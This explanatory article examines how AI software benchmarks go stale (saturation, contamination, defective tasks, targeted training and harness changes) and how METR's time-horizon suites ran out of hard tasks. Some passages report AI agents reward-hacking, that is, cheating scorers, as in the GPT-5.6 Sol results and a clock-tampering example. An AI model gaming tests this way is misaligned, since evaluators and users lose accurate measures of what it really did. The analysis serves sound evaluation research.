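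Results like these are difficult to convert into a time horizon. One could time a researcher designing an evaluation, but the 50% horizon also requires tasks at which the agents succeed about half the time and a clear line between success and failure. A label such as "borderline above the bar" shows that the models have improved, but not by how many hours their time horizon has grown.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that understanding this more fully would take much more work. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. Experts have to review each new model's work, and they have to apply the same standard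 every time for the results to form a trend.

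## Why software benchmarks go stale

A software benchmark rarely stays useful for more than a year or two, even when automatic scoring gives every new agent the same tasks and tests and nobody has to keep human judges consistent. Benchmarks go stale for five separate reasons, and testers need a different check for each.

| Cause | What goes wrong | How testers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best agents solve nearly every task | Scores bunch together near the top |
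| Contamination | The model saw tasks or solutions in training | It recalls details the task doesn't mention, or does worse on new or disguised tasks |
| Defective tasks | Tests reject correct solutions, which sets a false ceiling | Engineers examine the tasks that strong agents keep failing |
| Training aimed at the tested kind of task | Agents improve more on this kind of task than on related work | Scores rise faster than on work of a different kind |
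| Changes of harness | New tools or limits change a model's score | Testers rerun an old model in the new harness |

These causes can mask one another. Defective tasks keep scores down, so agents may seem to have room to improve when they have already solved every solvable task. Contamination can then raise scores, even on tasks that should be impossible.

### Measuring saturation

A benchmark loses much of its value well before agents solve every task. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p, and its success follows a logistic curve. If its ability grows by a small amount δ on the logit scale, p rises by about p(1 − p) · δ. The outcome of a single attempt has variance p(1 − p). The information an attempt gives about the agent's ability is the square of p(1 − p) divided by this variance. That information therefore also equals p(1 − p), so it shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1.

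Testers learn the most from a task that agents solve half the time, because the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p) for a success rate p, reaches its maximum of 0.25 there. At a 95% success rate the variance is 0.0475, about a fifth as much, so testers need roughly five such tasks to learn as much as from one at 50%. At 99% they need about 25. Tasks that agents almost never solve are as uninformative as those they almost always solve.

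Near the top, the uncertainty also becomes lopsided. In this invented example, a suite's 20 longest tasks each take people eight hours, the time horizon depends only on these tasks, and the slope β is 0.6:

| Tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 6 hours |
| 10 of 20 | 8 hours |
| 11 of 20 | 10 hours |
| 17 of 20 | 59 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 101 hours |
| 19 of 20 | 240 hours |
| 20 of 20 | No upper limit |

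For an agent that solves 10 tasks, one more success or failure changes the horizon by about two hours. For an agent that solves 18, one more failure lowers it from 101 hours to 59, while one more success raises it to 240. Each task gives less information about a more able agent, so the results can rule out horizons that are far too short but not those that are far too long. METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 also extends further above the estimate than below it.

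### How SWE-bench tasks are made

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests on the code before and after the human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. An agent's patch has to pass these tests and others that check existing features, a median of 51 per task.

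In October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose files for it by matching words, and the model then wrote a single patch, so it was not working as an agent. In one setting, the program found none of the right files for almost half of the tasks. When Claude 2 received the right files, it solved 4.8%.

Better harnesses contributed to the early gains. OpenAI reported in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks, depending on the harness, on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench.

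OpenAI had also found tasks that were nearly impossible. In one, the test required the exact wording of a warning that the issue didn't mention. Developers had settled on that wording in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three people per task, and dropped the 68.3% in which at least one of them saw a serious problem. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

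GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from a larger share of easy tasks.

The developers also estimated how long each fix would take. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, compared these estimates with the size of the human fixes:

| Estimated human time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
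|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | Three tasks | Not given |

METR's contractors needed longer for some of the easiest tasks, but most of the benchmark's tasks were still short. If typical tasks in the first three groups take 8, 30 and 120 minutes, the hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, meaning it completes tasks of that length half the time, would solve about four fifths of the benchmark and be close to saturating it.

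The tasks were also narrow in other ways. Almost half came from one project, the web framework Django, and 87% were bug fixes.

### A ceiling below 100%

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the models or the tasks explained the small gain. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

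In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test for the code checker pylint imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task didn't mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one fault, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

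The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which were hard for o3, and not to the other 362. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those 82 tasks were all impossible and the rest were sound, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. An agent that scored 80.9% would then have solved about 97% of the sound tasks, so the benchmark would be nearly saturated.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If an agent's 80.9% included 31 of the 82 defective tasks, it would have solved only about 89% of the sound ones. We can't tell from the score alone how many defective tasks the agent solved.

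Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. OpenAI's later audit covered more tasks and used more reviewers, which may explain its higher figure. Even a small share of errors can matter when scores are close to the maximum. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so the differences between these models' scores may be only noise.

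### What models remember

SWE-bench's tasks and solutions were public from the start. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models scored about the same on issues from before 2023 as on later ones. They also pointed out that anyone could collect new issues by the same method. But the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified stayed the same, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

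In its 2026 audit, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and used it to question three other models for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix when given only a task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. While solving a Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting called `edit_only` that the hidden tests required but the issue didn't explicitly specify.

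A model may remember a task and still be able to solve it without the memory. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) therefore compares models' results on tasks from different projects. The models saw only the text of an issue and the project's name, and had to name the file that contained the bug. They named the right file for up to 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but for at most 53% of the tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. The outside projects included well-known ones such as NumPy and PyTorch, which models have also seen in training, so general familiarity with popular code can't easily explain the gap.

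*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how disguising the projects affected scores. The researchers reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Django's "QuerySet", for example, could become "LedgerSuite". The scores of three models on all 500 tasks fell by 6 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model lost 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks chosen for showing the strongest signs of memorization.

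Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the issue had little effect. In one case, an agent took 37 steps to fix the original code and 217 to reach the same patch in the disguised version. To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise doesn't add much difficulty. With so few solved tasks, though, the check could have missed a small effect.

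An agent that knows Django well has a real advantage when it works on Django. But most developers work on private code that the model has never seen, so the original score overstates how well the agent would do for them.

Contamination inflates scores more on long tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the ten best scores on SWE-bench Verified without the tasks it identified as contaminated. Overall scores fell by up to 11.8%, which would lower a score of 75% to about 66%. Scores fell by more than 20% on tasks of one to four hours and by less than 10% on shorter tasks. Long tasks also best distinguish strong agents from one another, so contamination most distorts the part of the benchmark that is still useful for comparing them.

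Memorization can also change the ranking of models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build whole programs from a specification, then measured how many of the 12-token sequences in their code matched the public originals. More than half of the sequences in Claude Fable 5's code matched on 30 of 186 tasks. Eight other models did not have that much overlap on any task.

Researchers disagree about whether a solution in the issue text counts as a leak. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites Aleithan and colleagues' finding that the issue or its comments contained the solution for 32.67% of successful patches. Brand and Denain object that people who report bugs often suggest a fix, so such tasks are realistic. These tasks make the benchmark easier, but the advantage is the same for every model.

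### SWE-bench Pro

After its February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), people checked all 1,865 of the benchmark's tasks, which come from 41 projects and could take a professional hours or days. Only the tasks from 11 projects are public. Another 12 projects are in a held-out set, and the remaining 18 belong to start-ups that gave Scale AI access to private code.

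On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each task. The agents and researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set), and the engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it.

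Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. If they were all impossible, no agent could have scored much above 70%, but one scored 80.3%. That agent solved 587 tasks, which must include at least 56 that the first review called broken, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes, and the engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks. Agents may also have guessed or remembered unstated requirements. OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find weak tests because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

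OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that these benchmarks rank, which is a reason for caution. In the first audit, it chose tasks that its own model had failed, used its own model to question competitors' models, and published selected examples instead of the share of tasks each model could recall. But OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified, so it was also criticising its own work.

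Other researchers' work supports the main findings. Liang and colleagues found signs of memorization in 2025, before either audit, and Chen and colleagues found more in September 2026 with a different method. Epoch AI now marks SWE-bench Verified as flawed. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks (66%). Some of the repaired tasks may have been usable before, but OpenAI's figure of 30% doesn't look exaggerated.

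### Practice and changing equipment

Developers can train agents on several collections of tasks like SWE-bench's. Jimenez and colleagues published 19,000 training tasks along with SWE-bench, all from projects that the benchmark doesn't use. *SWE-Next* (2026) cites several later collections for training software agents, including SWE-Gym and SWE-smith.

Training an agent to fix issues teaches it a real skill, so the score may still be a fair measure of how well it fixes them. The score is misleading when people treat it as a measure of programming in general. Testing the agent on new issues from new projects can't reveal this problem, because the agent has practised that kind of task. Testers have to compare its score with its results on different work, such as designing a system or turning a vague request into a plan. Even then, a lower result may only mean that the other work is harder,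 so this is the most difficult of the five causes to measure.

People also tune harnesses to a benchmark. Brand and Denain report that a custom harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. A version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% in a harness DeepSeek used. If a new model comes with a new harness, either could have raised the score, and only running the old model in the new harness can separate their effects.

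In February 2026, Epoch AI gave its agents new tools, environments and token limits, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Scores rose significantly, so Epoch AI now leaves the older runs out of its main chart. It also deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, because agents could otherwise look it up.

The set of tasks can change as well. Some tasks don't run reliably on every computer, so OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how the agent would have done on the missing 23. The true difference is probably much smaller, since Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and estimates that this has almost no effect.

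One way to check a harness is to reproduce a known result. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used OpenAI's own coding harness to reproduce the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

### Private, new and repaired tasks

Private tasks reduce contamination because their solutions are not on the public internet. This protection weakens with use, since testers have to send the tasks to a company's servers every time they test its model. Private tasks also don't address saturation, training on similar tasks or changes of harness. Their defects are harder for outsiders to find, because other researchers can't audit SWE-bench Pro's private tasks the way OpenAI could audit its public ones.

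Another remedy is to keep collecting tasks that are newer than the models. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) and *SWE-rebench* (2025) describe two benchmarks that do this automatically, and leading agents score much lower on them. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified, but in the study by Chen and colleagues it solved 17.27% of the new SWE-rebench tasks.

Contamination can't explain that whole gap of almost 30 points, because disguising the old tasks lowered the same model's score by only 11.2 points. The new tasks may also be harder, and more of them may be defective. Developers screened the tasks for SWE-bench Verified and discarded about two thirds of those they checked. Adding new tasks with an automatic pipeline reduces contamination, but it can let in tasks whose tests no reasonable solution would pass.

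New tasks also don't stay new. A task from March 2026 can't be in the training data of a model trained before then, but it may be in that of the model's successor. Each batch is different, so scores from different months are comparable only if testers rerun the older models on the newer tasks. Small batches add noise. With 110 tasks, a score of 17% has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 25%. SWE-rebench does avoid changes of harness by running every model five times in the same simple one. But agents that have practised on issues of this kind will have the same advantage on new ones, and if they come to solve nearly all such issues, new batches will be too easy to distinguish between them.

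For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours repairing defects in the benchmark. Whenever one engineer revised an instruction, a second had to solve the task from the text alone. The testers also cut off internet access so that the agents couldn't look up the human fix, and they ran the tests on each patch in a clean environment.

The best agents then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, or all but four. The repairs evidently removed most of the artificial limit on scores, but this only showed that the benchmark was saturated. Some of the solutions may also come from memory, because clearer instructions don't remove a public fix from a model's training data. Repair also doesn't offset training on similar tasks, and it creates a new break in the series because scores on the old and new versions are not comparable.

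Only harder tasks help against saturation, and SWE-bench Pro was itself an attempt to provide them. The repaired version includes a separate set of its 51 hardest tasks, on which agents score from 52.9% to 98.0%. These tasks still separate weaker agents from stronger ones, but the best agent fails only one of them, which leaves almost no room to measure a better agent.

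## How METR's timed suite ran out of hard tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, unlike a SWE-bench score, which can't go above 100%. METR's scale could in principle continue from hours to weeks and years, but to find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks of about that length and some that are longer. The longest task in TH1 took people 16 hours, according to METR's comparison of time horizons across domains.

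### How long a suite lasts

If time horizons double at a steady rate, the remaining life of a suite is:

remaining life = doubling time × log₂(longest usable task ÷ present time horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the best agent's horizon and the longest usable task length. A length is usable if the suite has enough sound tasks of that length to measure a success rate, so one very long task isn't enough.

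In March 2025, the best model in the study by Kwa and colleagues had a time horizon of about 1 hour, so TH1 had room for log₂(16) = 4 doublings, from 1 hour to 16 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, four doublings would take 14.4 months, until mid-May 2026. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

The match is partly circular, because the 3.6-month doubling time dates from November 2026. In 2025, METR's main estimate was seven months, and at that rate the suite would have lasted 28 months, until July 2027. METR also thought that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every four months. At that faster rate, TH1 would have lasted 16 months, which was nearly right.

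The formula also shows why it is hard to extend a suite's life. Tasks twice as long add only one doubling time, or 3.6 months. To gain a year, METR needs tasks ten times as long, and to gain two years, it needs tasks a hundred times as long.

A suite's estimates also become imprecise well before a model's time horizon reaches the longest task. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on TH1 was almost two doublings below the longest task, but the upper end of its confidence interval was already above it.

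The table shows METR's main readings from TH1 to TH2. The second and third readings come from METR's January release of TH1.1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values for Claude Opus 4.5 after METR corrected its curve fitting in March.

| Date of the estimate | Suite | Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour | 28 to 94 minutes |
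| Late 2025 | TH1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| After the March 2026 fix | TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| After the March 2026 fix | TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| May 2026 | TH1.1 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours |
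| June 2026 | TH1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores cheating |
| November 2026 | TH2 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | Rounded figure from press reports |

### New tasks and a steeper trend

METR first extended the suite with TH1.1, ten months after TH1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, with the removals and changes affecting about 40% of the old tasks. All the new tasks came from HCAST. METR had not used them in 2025, but they had since passed its quality checks. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, a faulty scorer or an easy way to "reward-hack", which means getting a high score without doing the work.

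METR then calculated new time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. These are some of the changes:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
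| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The new values are roughly within the old confidence intervals, though the value for the later GPT-4 version is just below its interval. But horizons mostly fell for old models and rose for new ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises a year's growth from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR attributes the difference to the new tasks, which probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, though it also used fewer models for the new trend.

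METR had changed its harness software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, it ran three models on the new tasks in both harnesses. GPT-4o's time horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119, so the new software explains little of the change.

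Comparisons like these are possible only while the old models are available. METR couldn't rerun some of the 33 models because their developers had withdrawn them. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, so METR kept their TH1 values in its long-run trend. It had tested an early version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew those two models. As more early models are withdrawn, fewer will be left to link later suites to the start of the chart.

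The additional long tasks in TH1.1 made the estimates more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of the 14 in TH1. Across the whole suite, 29% of the human times were values supplied by experts, according to Fithian, up from about an eighth in TH1.

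### The last models on the old scale

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, days after TH1.1, and was already too capable for the new suite to measure precisely. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours. A 12-hour time horizon could double about 1.3 times before reaching that limit, which would take just under five months if horizons doubled every 3.6 months. If only tasks of up to 16 hours were usable, it would reach the limit in about six weeks.

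David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's estimate from about 14½ hours, as he remembered it, to something like 8 or 20.

Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact. METR's next measurement didn't settle the question, because it gave only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon.

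Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus called this a red herring, because the suite had run out of hard tasks only at the 50% success threshold. Agents still failed often enough to leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80%, and more at 95%. He also objected to looking only at jobs that take a day or two, since software engineers may oversee projects that last months or years.

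Measuring at 80% success left some room, but not much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which is two doublings, or about seven months, short of 16 hours. The 95% horizon would be far shorter. With the slope of the invented agent from earlier sections (β = 0.6), it would be about a thirtieth of the 50% horizon, or half an hour for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Measuring that would require a different suite from METR's, with many half-hour tasks and almost no faults in their scorers. Marcus is right that agents were still unreliable, but that didn't let METR compare the best ones with each other.

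As of 6 October, METR's chart page had logged no update since 8 May, according to Metavert. In the meantime, other people estimated time horizons from broader indices of capability. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such an estimate assumes that the relationship between the index and the time horizon holds for tasks longer than any on which it has been tested.

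### How to score an agent that cheats

In June 2026, METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures differ in how METR scored the runs in which the agent cheated, and METR did not consider them robust. The highest is about nine times as long as the longest task in the suite.

The same thing happens in the previous section's invented suite of 20 eight-hour tasks if an agent solves 11 honestly, cheats on 7 and fails 2.

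| Treatment of the 7 tasks with cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11 of 20 | 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 11 of 13 | 57 hours |
| Count them as successes | 18 of 20 | 101 hours |

Counting runs in which the agent cheated as successes is hard to defend, because the agent did not do the work that the human developers were timed on. For example, someone who asks for a faster program gains nothing if the agent tampers with the clock instead.

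Leaving out the runs in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have solved those tasks as often as the others. If it cheats mainly when the honest solution is hard, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set and the estimated time horizon is too long.

Counting cheating as failure gives the most cautious estimate. It measures how often the agent does the job, which is what an employer would want to know. But it may underestimate the agent's ability, because an agent that found a shortcut may never have tried to solve the task legitimately. A developer might get more legitimate solutions from the same model by changing the instructions or using a scorer that is harder to exploit.

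METR could narrow the range by closing the loophole in each affected task and running the agent again. That takes staff time for every task, and a more capable agent may find a new loophole. Loopholes are probably a bigger problem in long tasks, because their larger working environments offer more ways to cheat and their scorers have more to check.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update on how well public models do at work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary of the report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new suite, TH2, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also tested judgment in ways that don't produce a time horizon.

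Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) takes its main results from The Information. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. "Can finish" presumably means succeeding half the time, as in METR's earlier headline figures, so the article's title overstates the result.

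These figures fit the last readings on TH1.1 well. Assuming a 40-hour work week and a September release for OpenAI's Astra, a doubling time of 3.6 months implies a horizon of about 10 hours in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's standard curve put that model at 12 hours, and a version with the same slope for all models put it at a little over 8. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours was also close. But this check uses round numbers, and the doubling time was probably estimated partly from the same models.

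Time horizons on TH2 double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which looks slower than the 89 days that METR reported in January for models since 2024. This doesn't mean that progress has slowed, because the two suites contain different tasks, the trends may start in different years, and METR's correction in March shortened the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are a more serious source of uncertainty. METR has timed many people on 4-hour tasks, but it relies on estimates for 40-hour tasks. Suppose the best agent's time horizon grows from 4 hours to 40 hours in one year. It has then doubled 3.3 times, or once every 3.6 months. If the 40-hour tasks really take people 20 hours, it has doubled only 2.3 times, or once every 5.2 months.

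ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling times robust, but it could not test for a bias that grows with a task's difficulty, so the finding doesn't extend to an error like this. The work-week and 3.6-month figures therefore depend on the same judgments about how long the longest tasks take.

The update also covers only public models, but AI companies use some models internally before releasing them. If a company's internal model is one doubling ahead of the public ones, the suite will run out of hard tasks for that model 3.6 months earlier.

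Starting from 40 hours, TH2 needs usable tasks of about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, to last a year. To last two years, it would need tasks of roughly 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

### What it costs to time long tasks

The cost of timing people rises in proportion to task length. At an assumed $100 an hour, four attempts at a 40-hour task cost $16,000. If all four succeeded, the bonus scheme METR used for TH1 would add $12,000, with $8,000 for finishing and $4,000 for the fastest. If half the attempts fail, as they did on METR's earlier tasks, getting four usable times takes eight attempts and $32,000 in hourly pay alone.

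Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Four human attempts at each of 20 such tasks would take 12,800 hours, about five times the 2,529 hours behind the original time-horizon paper. At $100 an hour, they would cost $1.28 million.

Time is a limit as well as money. As Lee points out, many programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend several weeks on one task. Someone who worked on a 160-hour task for ten hours a week would need 16 weeks, by which time the best agent's time horizon would have doubled. Hiring many people at once shortens the project as a whole, but it doesn't shorten each attempt.

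METR can't hire all the developers on the first day, because it first has to write the task and check the scorer. A fault found only after three weeks of work may make an attempt useless, and if METR then changes the instructions at all, it has to start again with someone new.

The baseliners also have to work without unauthorized AI tools. Some developers had refused to join METR's second productivity trial because of a similar rule, and a month-long task would be a considerably bigger commitment. Those who accept may be unusual, for example because they have little experience with AI tools or badly need the work, so their times may not be representative of other developers' times.

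Lee suggests that tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep the suite useful for at least another couple of years. That estimate fits the slower growth of earlier years, when the time horizon doubled every 6.5 months. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 160 hours takes 3.7 doublings, which is two years at that rate but only about 13 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. Much of the new tasks' useful life might be over by the time METR had finished timing them.

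### Estimates and other substitutes

Estimating how long tasks take humans, instead of timing people, avoids most of the cost and delay. In METR's earlier check, about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The main danger with week-long tasks is that all the estimators will misjudge them in the same direction, for instance by forgetting how much time people lose to dead ends.

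To help detect an average error in its time estimates, METR could draw a few of the long tasks at random, time people doing them, and correct all the estimates by the average error it finds. If the errors varied as much as in METR's earlier check and the timings were perfectly accurate, five tasks would show the average error to within a factor of about 1.9 at 80% confidence, and sixteen would narrow that to 1.4. The tasks have to be chosen at random because the ones that people manage to finish are likely to be shorter or clearer.

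Another option is to build a benchmark from very large jobs. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a benchmark from Epoch AI in which agents have to rebuild entire programs without seeing the original source code. These tasks can be much longer than a bug fix, and testers have a clear standard because the copy should behave like the original. As agents improve, testers can choose larger existing programs instead of inventing new jobs.

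A larger program makes the job longer, but as with the Bun port, the human time remains a guess unless somebody pays developers to do the work. A model may also have memorized a public program's code even if the testers hide it, as the matches between Claude Fable 5's programs and public originals in *E2E-SWE* suggest. And rebuilding a program with known behaviour involves few of the decisions that take up time when a team designs something new. Success on such tasks is good evidence of ability at long, well-specified coding, but the tasks can't replace a varied suite.

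METR could also share the work of collecting human times if other benchmark developers reported them too. Some developers already have people solve their tasks to check them. The engineers who did this for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* could have recorded their times with almost no extra work. OpenAI already reports estimated hours for its internal research tasks.

Pooling such data would produce many more tasks than METR can build, but the times would not be directly comparable. A maintainer may need only a few minutes for a task that takes someone new to the code an hour. Annotators' guesses can also distort the doubling time, as they probably did for SWE-bench Verified. Benchmark developers would therefore have to report who did the tasks, how well they knew the code, how many failed and which times are estimates. They would also have to test some of the same models so that others could put the results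 on one scale.

Human times on more benchmarks would make it easier to continue the trend on another benchmark with longer tasks after one saturates, but they would not prevent saturation.

METR's expenditure horizon doesn't use pass marks, because a task like the NanoGPT speedrun is never complete. An agent that matches the current record can still try to beat it. The volunteers have made 82 documented improvements, according to The Decoder.

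The human side of that comparison is also an estimate. Two contributors said each 1% gain took 16 hours of work, and METR got a roughly matching estimate from Claude Opus 4.6. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which the public list of improvements doesn't show. A single competition can't represent software work in general. The method is most useful alongside a task suite, for work where a better result is always possible and easy to measure.

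### Training for the tasks that matter most

An agent's time horizon depends mainly on its results on tasks near the length at which it begins to fail. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's suite has so few of these tasks that a company could raise its model's time horizon by training the model for them.

Suppose an agent solves 10 of the 20 eight-hour tasks in the invented suite, so its time horizon is 8 hours. The company then trains it on one kind of problem, and it solves four more, which raises its horizon to 21 hours. That increase equals about five months of ordinary progress, even if the agent has become no better at anything else. If the four tasks belonged to one family, METR's lower weights for large task families would reduce the effect but not remove it.

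The change from TH1 to TH1.1 partly tests whether companies had trained their models on the particular tasks in TH1. If they had, the models should have done worse when METR added 73 tasks it had not used before. Instead, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which is evidence against simple memorization of the old suite.

The results on the new tasks are weaker evidence against agents having been trained for this type of work. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, so an agent that had practised on similar problems would do well on them too. The fall in GPT-4's time horizon and the rise in GPT-5's would fit that explanation, but also METR's view that the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty.

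Barry's test without the public tasks supports the same conclusion for most models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon depended heavily on five RE-Bench tasks. This shows that skill at one narrow kind of work can add several hours to a time horizon, but it doesn't prove that the model was trained specifically for those tasks.

A single round of targeted training would raise one point on the chart without making the trend permanently steeper. To keep the doubling time artificially short, companies would have to train every new model on longer tasks, and eventually that would be hard to distinguish from teaching models to do long software tasks in general. The objection therefore applies more strongly to comparisons of two models released a few months apart than to the growth since 2019.

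### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Growth that looks exponential may turn out to be the start of an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form, the time horizon h at time t is:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when the time horizon is half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, so a good fit to early data doesn't favor one over the other. Moss found that four kinds of trend fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well.

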